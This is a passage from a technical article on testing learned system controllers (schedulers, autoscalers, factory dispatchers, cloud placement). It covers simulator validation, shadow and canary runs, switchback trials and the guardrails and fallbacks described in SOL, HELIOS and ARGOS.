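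Jarmak doesn't count this case as primary evidence and calls fixed-arrival replay a "reasoned transfer" from other fields, not a controlled result for coding agents. The trace also leaves out difficult tasks that people sent elsewhere and tasks they never submitted because the old system was slow.

One trace is rarely enough to test a controller. *The Workflow Trace Archive* (2019) simulated two scheduling rules, first come first served and shortest job first, on traces from five sources, with the machines about 70% busy in each case. The relative performance of the two rules differed from source to source. An operator with a single site can at least replay traces from different seasons and include its busiest weeks.

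### Decisions based on old information

Most simulators give the controller exact, current information when it makes a decision, but on a factory floor it often lacks this. Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics*, describe three problems that result. Messages from machines and planning software arrive with different delays, so the controller may combine a machine's current status with a job's status from several minutes earlier. A job that was available when the controller chose it may be on hold when the command arrives. And when a dispatch fails, the records often don't show whether the controller chose badly, a machine broke down or a worker intervened.

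Hoss and Klarmann propose a layer of software between the controller and the factory. For each decision, it takes one snapshot of the available information and offers the controller only jobs that both the shop floor and the planning software appear to allow. If an important update arrives before the command takes effect, the layer cancels the decision and takes a new snapshot. It records separately what the controller chose, how the planning software responded, what physically happened and whether a person stepped in. When a decision fails, the controller is at fault if the snapshot already showed the obstacle; otherwise, the cause was late or missing information.

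They tested the layer in a simulation of one machine with two hand-written rules, in 50 runs per rule and condition. The time between reading the information and committing to a job was 0.85 units. The table gives the mean lateness of jobs, weighted by priority:

| Delay of updates (time units) | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
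| 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The layer helps only if updates arrive while it can still cancel the decision. In the last row, about 14% of delays are shorter than 0.85 units, and the benefit almost disappears. At the middle setting, invalid dispatches fell from 61.81 to 48.68 per run, and invalid dispatches made when an obstacle was already visible fell from 15.90 to zero.

Throughput stayed at about 0.127 jobs per time unit, which Hoss and Klarmann take as evidence that the layer does not reduce capacity. But the machine was only about 70% busy, and at that load a small loss of capacity would not lower throughput.

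The study involved no learned policy and no real factory, so it can't show how much late information would hurt a learned dispatcher's performance. Testers can still adopt its ideas of delaying each source of simulated data as much as the real one and sorting failures by cause. Retraining may help a candidate that ignores visible obstacles, but the remedy for late data is usually faster reporting.

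### Checking a simulator against the records

Before relying on a simulator, testers can run the incumbent controller in it and compare the results with the operating records. Throughput at ordinary loads is a weak test, so they should also check whether the simulated queue begins to grow at the same load as the real one did. The simulator should reproduce the high latency percentiles for each class of job and the number of failures.

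A simulator should reproduce what happened during past disturbances as well as on ordinary days. Suppose a power cut left a backlog that took three hours to clear, but the simulated backlog clears in 40 minutes. The simulator may leave out client retries or the time that machines need to restart, and it would make any candidate controller seem to recover faster than it really would. Testers should compare the simulator with records from a period they did not use to adjust it.

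Failure counts vary by chance. If a railway recorded 12 deadlocks last year, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 21 a year. A simulator that produces 8 a year is therefore consistent with the records, but one that produces 2 is not.

A simulator must reproduce the incumbent's results, but that doesn't show that it can predict another controller's. In the two-machine example, the replay reproduces the incumbent's results perfectly because its run times come from the incumbent, yet the completion time it predicts for the candidate is less than half the true one. The simulator must therefore also predict the results of a controller whose records were not used to build it, such as an earlier version or the incumbent with different settings. Alomar and colleagues checked this by leaving out one streaming algorithm, and *Eva* compares simulated with actual costs for different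 schedulers. The check is stricter if the other controller behaves very differently from the incumbent. In the streaming study, the conventional simulators' errors grew as the simulated algorithm's choices diverged from those of the recorded one.

How accurate the simulator must be depends on the pass limit. If the simulator makes every job 5% too fast under both controllers, the error largely cancels when testers compare them, but an error that affects only the candidate remains. With a non-inferiority margin of 1% of throughput, a simulator that is 5% wrong about unfamiliar controllers can't support a pass, however many runs the testers add. Contention between services, which the simulators in the study by Khilji and colleagues left out, could easily cause such an error.

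A small experiment can sometimes supply the missing number. In the two-machine example, the verdict depends on whether two jobs that share a machine take more or less than 15 minutes. Testers could run a few dozen such pairs on a spare machine and put the measured times into the simulator, without giving the candidate control of anything.

### A pass in simulation permits a trial on the real machine

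Even an accurate simulator usually leaves out the software that connects a policy to the machine. *RL in Particle Accelerators* (Santamaria Garcia, 2026), a presentation on a proposed test facility at the American laboratory SLAC, describes how researchers train controllers for particle beams in simulation. They then freeze the policy and evaluate it on roughly 100 to 1,000 simulated runs with unfamiliar starting conditions. They use the results to decide whether the controller is ready for tests on the real machine, but passing this evaluation does not guarantee that deployment will succeed.

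Santamaria Garcia lists several ways a correct policy can fail at this point. The control system may scale measurements differently from the simulator, a hardware limit may cut off a command, or the next measurement may come before the machine has settled. Schedulers can have the same faults. If an autoscaler learned from utilisation values between 0 and 1 and the live monitoring software reports percentages, a half-idle service appears as 50 instead of 0.5, and the autoscaler may add copies until it reaches its limit. Thousands of simulated runs wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because the simulator and the policy use the same scale.

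An accelerator allows at most about 1,000 control steps in a day of beam time, while training takes between 100,000 and 100 million simulated steps. Santamaria Garcia therefore recommends replaying each real-machine session in the simulator and measuring the gap between the two. If the gap is larger than the improvement the candidate showed in simulation, the candidate's earlier pass in simulation is no longer evidence of an improvement.

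## How is a candidate tried on the live system, and what guards it there?

Once a candidate passes tests in simulation and on replayed records, operators can bring it onto the live system in stages. It first makes decisions that nobody carries out, then controls a small part of the system, and finally is tested against the incumbent.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the candidate receives live data and the testers record its decisions, but the incumbent stays in control. This is the safest way to find faults in the connection between the candidate and the live system, such as monitoring that reports percentages to an autoscaler trained on fractions. Testers can also count impossible decisions, measure decision times at peak load and examine cases where the candidate and the incumbent disagree.

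A shadow run can't show what the candidate's decisions would have led to. Suppose a service runs at 83% utilisation and the incumbent leaves it alone. A candidate that calls for one more copy at that load requests it at every check, because the copy is never added. With checks every 15 seconds, the log contains 40 requests after ten minutes. The log would look the same whether the candidate, if it were in control, would have stopped after adding one copy or kept adding copies until it reached its limit.

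Predictions are easier to check. If a candidate scheduler chooses machines by predicted run time, testers can compare its prediction for the machine the incumbent chose with the actual run time as soon as the job ends.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, the candidate controls a small part of the system, such as 20 of 10,000 machines. This limits the damage it can do, but also how much testers can learn. If the candidate fails once in 1,000 machine-days, a five-day test on 20 machines has only a 10% chance of revealing a failure. At the same rate, full deployment would cause about ten failures a day.

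Small randomised tests can also mislead when an algorithm's effects change with wide deployment, as *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) warns. One of its examples is a program that changes how many connections it opens. Suppose 100 users share a link that divides its capacity equally among connections. With one connection each, every user gets 1%. If one user opens two, that user gets almost 2%, and a canary would show speed nearly doubling. If everyone opens two, each user gets 1% again.

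A canary release can reveal crashes and other obvious faults, but it can't reliably predict the effect of full deployment when the canary shares resources with the rest of the system. In that case, the treatment one participant receives can affect another's result, which statisticians call interference.

### How much live data a small difference needs

When users hardly affect one another, testers can assign them to controllers at random and compare the groups. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (*Learning in situ*, 2020) did this on Puffer, a public video-streaming website. The site randomly assigned each visit to one of five algorithms that choose video quality, without telling the viewer which one. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13 years of viewing.

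Only 4% of the streams stalled, so the share of viewing time lost to stalls depended on a small number of bad connections. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval for this share was ±13% to ±21% of its value. With one year per algorithm, the experiment could not have detected a 20% improvement. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 3% to 25% based on recorded network traces or live trials lasting hours or days.

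An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing it from ±17% to ±1% would take about 290 times as much data, or 720 years of video per algorithm. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, so one algorithm would need all of Puffer's traffic for 12 years. Even a large service may not have enough traffic. Yan and colleagues cite a Facebook trial in which 30 million streams showed no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

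The live results also differed from those in simulation. Pensieve, the learned controller for video quality, did not outperform a simple rule based on how much video the viewer's device had stored. Pensieve was at a disadvantage because it didn't receive the measure of picture quality that the other algorithms used. Retraining a learned algorithm on network traces from Puffer brought no clear improvement. The most successful algorithm, Fugu, uses learning only to predict how long each piece of video will take to arrive, and leaves the decision to a conventional planner. The service can check each prediction seconds later.

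A cluster can't simply copy this design, because both groups of jobs would share machines. Suppose ten fast machines take 5 minutes per job, ten slow ones take 15, and jobs arrive in groups of 20, one for each machine. The incumbent places jobs at random, so they take 10 minutes on average. In a randomised trial, the candidate controls half of the jobs and sends them all to the fast machines. Its jobs take 5 minutes, while the incumbent's must use the slow machines and take 15. The candidate looks three times as fast, but once it controls all 20 jobs, half of them must use the slow machines and the average is 10 minutes again.

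An operator with many separate clusters can avoid this by randomly assigning each cluster to one controller, but an operator with only one cluster has to run the controllers in turn.

### Switchback trials

A switchback trial divides time into intervals and randomly assigns each to the candidate or the incumbent. Only one controller runs the system at a time, so the two don't compete for machines. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* recommends this design over a before-and-after comparison, in which any other event could explain a change. In a switchback trial, another event distorts the result only if it coincides with one controller's intervals.

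The intervals can still affect one another, which is called carry-over. Suppose the candidate postpones large jobs and leaves 600 waiting at the end of its hour. The incumbent has to run them in the next hour, so its delays rise, while the candidate's look short. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) bases the design of a trial on how long carry-over lasts and proposes a procedure for estimating that time from the data.

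Testers can reduce carry-over by making the intervals longer or by ignoring the first part of each. Ignoring the first part removes some of the unfair delay from the incumbent's figures but doesn't add that delay to the candidate's, so testers should also record the backlog at each handover.

Long intervals make a trial slow, because analysts usually count each interval as one data point. With six-hour intervals, the 56 pairs that the earlier example needed for a 1% throughput margin would take 28 days. A real trial would probably take longer, because the two controllers no longer face the same arrivals. A railway could change controllers at night, when few trains run, but 56 pairs of days would take 16 weeks.

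### Reward and violations in a live trial

Testers can keep the arrivals identical on real machines if the requests are artificial. In *ARGOS*, Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026) did this with a service that maps where people move in a city. Each request gives an acceptable range for each of three settings: how much of the city the map covers, how much of the data it uses and how often it updates. A controller adjusts the settings within these ranges as the machines get busier. The trial used three virtual machines and simulated journeys in Seville, so the competition for resources was real but nobody depended on the maps.

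The trial compared two learned controllers, DQN and PPO (named after their training methods), with a fixed setting at the middle of each range. Each ran for 30 minutes on each of five sequences of arrivals, first at a realistic load and then in overload. Mateos-Bravo and colleagues reported violations separately from reward:

| Load and controller | Gain in mean reward over the fixed setting (95% interval) | Pairs won | Violations |
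|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, DQN | +0.221 (0.112 to 0.330) | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Realistic, PPO | +0.163 (0.110 to 0.216) | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Overload, DQN | +0.052 (−0.067 to 0.172) | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Overload, PPO | +0.110 (0.039 to 0.180) | 5 of 5 | 18 |

The fixed setting had no violations at either load. All 21 violations were late map updates, and they affected at most 0.12% of any controller's decision periods. In overload, PPO earned more reward than the fixed setting in every pair but broke more promises to clients. A test for higher reward would accept PPO, but a limit of no more violations than the incumbent would reject it.

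Mateos-Bravo and colleagues conclude that the controllers can work on this test system, but that the trial does not guarantee they will keep to clients' ranges in general. Five trials without a violation are weak evidence, because there would be a 5% chance of that result even if 45% of such half-hour trials contained one. The counts also exclude requests that the system never started to process, which in overload were about 100 of the 180 sent to each controller.

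The trial also left out two simple baselines that had earned a higher mean reward than either learned controller in an earlier stage with controlled workloads. One was a fixed setting chosen separately for each of five workloads, which did best on all of them. The other was a rule that lowers the settings under pressure and raises them afterwards. Its mean reward was 0.456, compared with 0.376 for DQN and 0.390 for PPO, but on the most demanding workload it earned only 0.006, while both learned controllers earned at least 0.255. A live comparison with the rule under overload would therefore have been especially useful.

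### Why the guardrail is part of what the operator accepts

A guardrail is a monitor or rule outside the learned controller that blocks or replaces its decisions when a stated condition fails. The fallback is whatever takes over, often the incumbent. An acceptance test should treat the candidate, the monitor and the fallback as one system, because any of them can change the result. For example, a strict monitor may limit the harm from a poor candidate, and a faulty monitor may block a good candidate most of the time.

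Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, describe a framework for learned programs that manage resources on individual servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It requires every program to include these checks:

| What SOL checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|
| Each measurement has a possible value | The program discards the measurement |
| Recent predictions were accurate enough | SOL sends a safe default instead, while the model keeps learning |
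| A prediction arrives before its deadline | The program takes a safe action without it |
| Customers' software and the server are not suffering | The program takes corrective action and pauses |

Developers must also supply a clean-up command that lets staff stop the program and restore the server without knowing how the program works.

Wang and colleagues built three such programs and deliberately broke them on one server. The first raises processor speed when this helps a customer's software. When its model was stuck at the highest speed, power use rose by 268% without the accuracy check and by 18% with it. When predictions stopped for 30 seconds, the deadline reduced the extra power from 36% to 3%. The second program lends out idle processor cores. The third moves less-used data to slower memory. On a workload designed to be hard to learn, it met its target 66% of the time without safeguards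 and 90% with them.

The researchers chose both the faults and the checks, so these results are weak evidence about faults they didn't foresee. The last check in the table can catch some of those, because it measures the effect on the server regardless of the cause, but it reacts later. When the memory program had only this check, it took several minutes to recover from one long violation.

### Guardrails for a whole operating system

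Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, object that SOL ties each monitor to one learned program, although several programs can together slow down a computer. They propose guardrails that developers would write as short rules for the operating system's kernel, its central part. Each rule would state a property, when to check it and what to do if it fails. They suggest six kinds of property:

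1. The inputs resemble the training data.
2. Similar inputs lead to similar decisions.
3. Every decision is legal, such as allocating only memory that exists.
4. The decisions are better than a simple baseline, such as choosing at random.
5. The model saves more time than it takes to run.
6. The whole system stays fair and no task starves.

The possible actions are to log the violation, switch to a fallback, retrain the model, or stop some tasks or lower their priority.

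The evidence comes from one example, LinnOS, a model that predicts when a storage drive will be slow so that the computer can send a request to another drive. Every second, a guardrail checked whether the model was wrongly sending more than 5% of requests to slow drives, and switched the model off if so. Average delay then fell. The published rule has no condition for switching the model back on, so a brief disturbance could leave it off indefinitely.

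Saxena and colleagues also warn that guardrails can trigger each other. For example, one might switch a learned scheduler off because tasks are waiting too long, and another might switch it back on because the fallback leaves processor cores idle. An operator therefore has to test all the guardrails together. The SIGOPS article on *LDOS*, the larger project behind this work, still lists such monitors as a research direction.

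### What HELIOS's safety contract covers

Some guardrails restrict every decision in advance instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Ding and Wang (2026), in *HELIOS*, use a language model to write short programs that decide where to run a company's online services, 200 of them in most experiments. The services run on machines rented from three cloud providers. Some are spot machines, which are cheap but which the provider can take back at any time. Fixed code around each program enforces five rules:

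1. A service can go only to a machine with enough unreserved capacity.
2. Premium services can't go to spot machines.
3. At most 5% of services, or ten out of 200, can move in each five-minute step.
4. A service has to stay where it is for at least six steps before the program can propose a move, and for another six after moving.
5. The code drops or corrects any proposal that breaks a rule, and treats a crash as no proposal.

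Ding and Wang derive a safety contract from these rules, meant to hold for any program, even a bad one. Under this contract, premium services never run on spot machines, at most ten services move per step, every placement fits the machine's reserved capacity at that moment, and the control loop always completes its step.

The contract doesn't limit downtime. In the simulator, a move takes a service offline for two steps, so a program that moves ten services per step can keep 20 of the 200 offline all the time without breaking the contract. One program came close to this, with 4,142 moves in two simulated days, and its services missed their targets 7.47% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 61%, from a run before the researchers corrected an error in the simulator.)

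That error let several services moving at the same time claim the same space on one machine. The contract forbids this, which shows how much it depends on the code that enforces it. The guarantee that the control loop always completes its step also seems to have a gap. The proof covers programs that crash, but a program in an endless loop doesn't crash, and Ding and Wang mention no time limit.

They also measured what happens without the guardrails, as spot machines disappear more often. In each cell, the first figure is the cost of a three-day run and the second is how often premium services missed their targets:

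| Rate of spot interruptions | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731, 0.17% | $219, 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691, 0.17% | $146, 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412, 0.17% | $825, 97.68% |

Removing the guardrails in ordinary conditions cuts the bill by 70% and does almost no harm. A live trial in an ordinary month would therefore favour removing them, even though they matter in a crisis. Testers have to create that rare condition themselves to see the guardrails' value. These results come only from simulation, and the normal interruption rates for two of the three providers are assumptions. Ding and Wang also removed all the guardrails together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them prevented the collapse.

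### Testing the monitor and the fallback

Testers should record how often the guardrail fires and how long the fallback stays in control. If the fallback runs 40% of the time, a good overall result may be mostly due to the fallback. An operator might require that the fallback run for no more than 1% of operating hours. False alarms can take up much of that time. A monitor that checks every second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will do so about six times a week. If the guardrail never fires during the trial, testers have not seen whether it works, so they need to trigger it deliberately, as Wang and colleagues did.

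The fallback often has to take over when the system is already in trouble. Suppose the system can process 100 jobs a second and the candidate leaves a backlog of 3,000. The backlog takes 10 minutes to clear if 95 new jobs arrive every second, and 50 minutes if 99 arrive. Testers should therefore force the switch to the fallback at peak load, with a long queue waiting.

An operator can also lose the fallback by giving up the machines that the candidate frees. Suppose the candidate can do the work of 100 machines with 96, and the operator gives up the other four. The incumbent then has too few machines to take over at peak load. The operator has to keep the four machines available, which reduces the saving, or find a fallback that needs only 96. SOL's memory program has a similar weakness. Its clean-up command moves data back to fast memory, but has to stop when the fast memory is full.

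Rollback time is the time it takes to detect a fault, switch controllers and undo the damage. SOL's processor-speed program waits at most five seconds for a prediction before it returns the processor to normal speed. HELIOS prevents mass moves by letting only ten services move per step, but the same limit means that moving all 200 back takes at least 100 minutes. If a bad controller delays 100 requests every second, a six-minute rollback leaves 36,000 late requests. On a railway, putting the old dispatcher back in charge doesn't clear a deadlock, so rollback time has to include the hours that staff need to move the trains.

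### Which changes require a new test

A pass applies only to the trained policy, monitor and fallback that were tested together, under the conditions of the test. ARGOS computes a digital fingerprint of every trained policy and rejects a run if the loaded policy doesn't match. An operator can use the same method to confirm that the policy in service is the one that passed.

The fingerprint stays the same when the surroundings change, though. The ARGOS controllers trained with one request at a time but had to share the machines among nine or ten in the overload trial. The rule for placing work on machines had also changed since their training. Saxena and colleagues warn that updates to the kernel or its drivers can make a model's training data out of date. An operator can decide in advance which changes require which tests:

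| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The whole acceptance test |
| New monitor settings or a new fallback | Deliberate failures, the switch at peak load and the live trial |
| New hardware, operating system or drivers | Checks of the simulator, capacity and decision time, then the live trial |
| Load, job mix or prices outside the tested range | Every pass limit, under the new conditions |

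The last row requires a written range. If the test covered loads up to 95 jobs a second and traffic reaches 110, the operator should switch to the fallback or add machines until a new test is complete. HELIOS's programs were selected using prices from a single day in July 2026. Ding and Wang suggest evolving new programs continually as prices change, but they haven't tested whether that would be stable.

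Retraining less often reduces the number of tests. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's predictor every day but could not measure any benefit over older versions. They caution that an old version might still fail suddenly when conditions change. Before retraining on a fixed schedule, an operator can check whether new versions are better than old ones.

SOL's programs keep learning while they run, some of them every second, so nobody can test each version before it takes control. The operator instead has to test and accept the learning procedure together with its guardrails, and test again when either changes. The most important part of the test is causing failures deliberately, because only the guardrails can keep a bad update from affecting customers.
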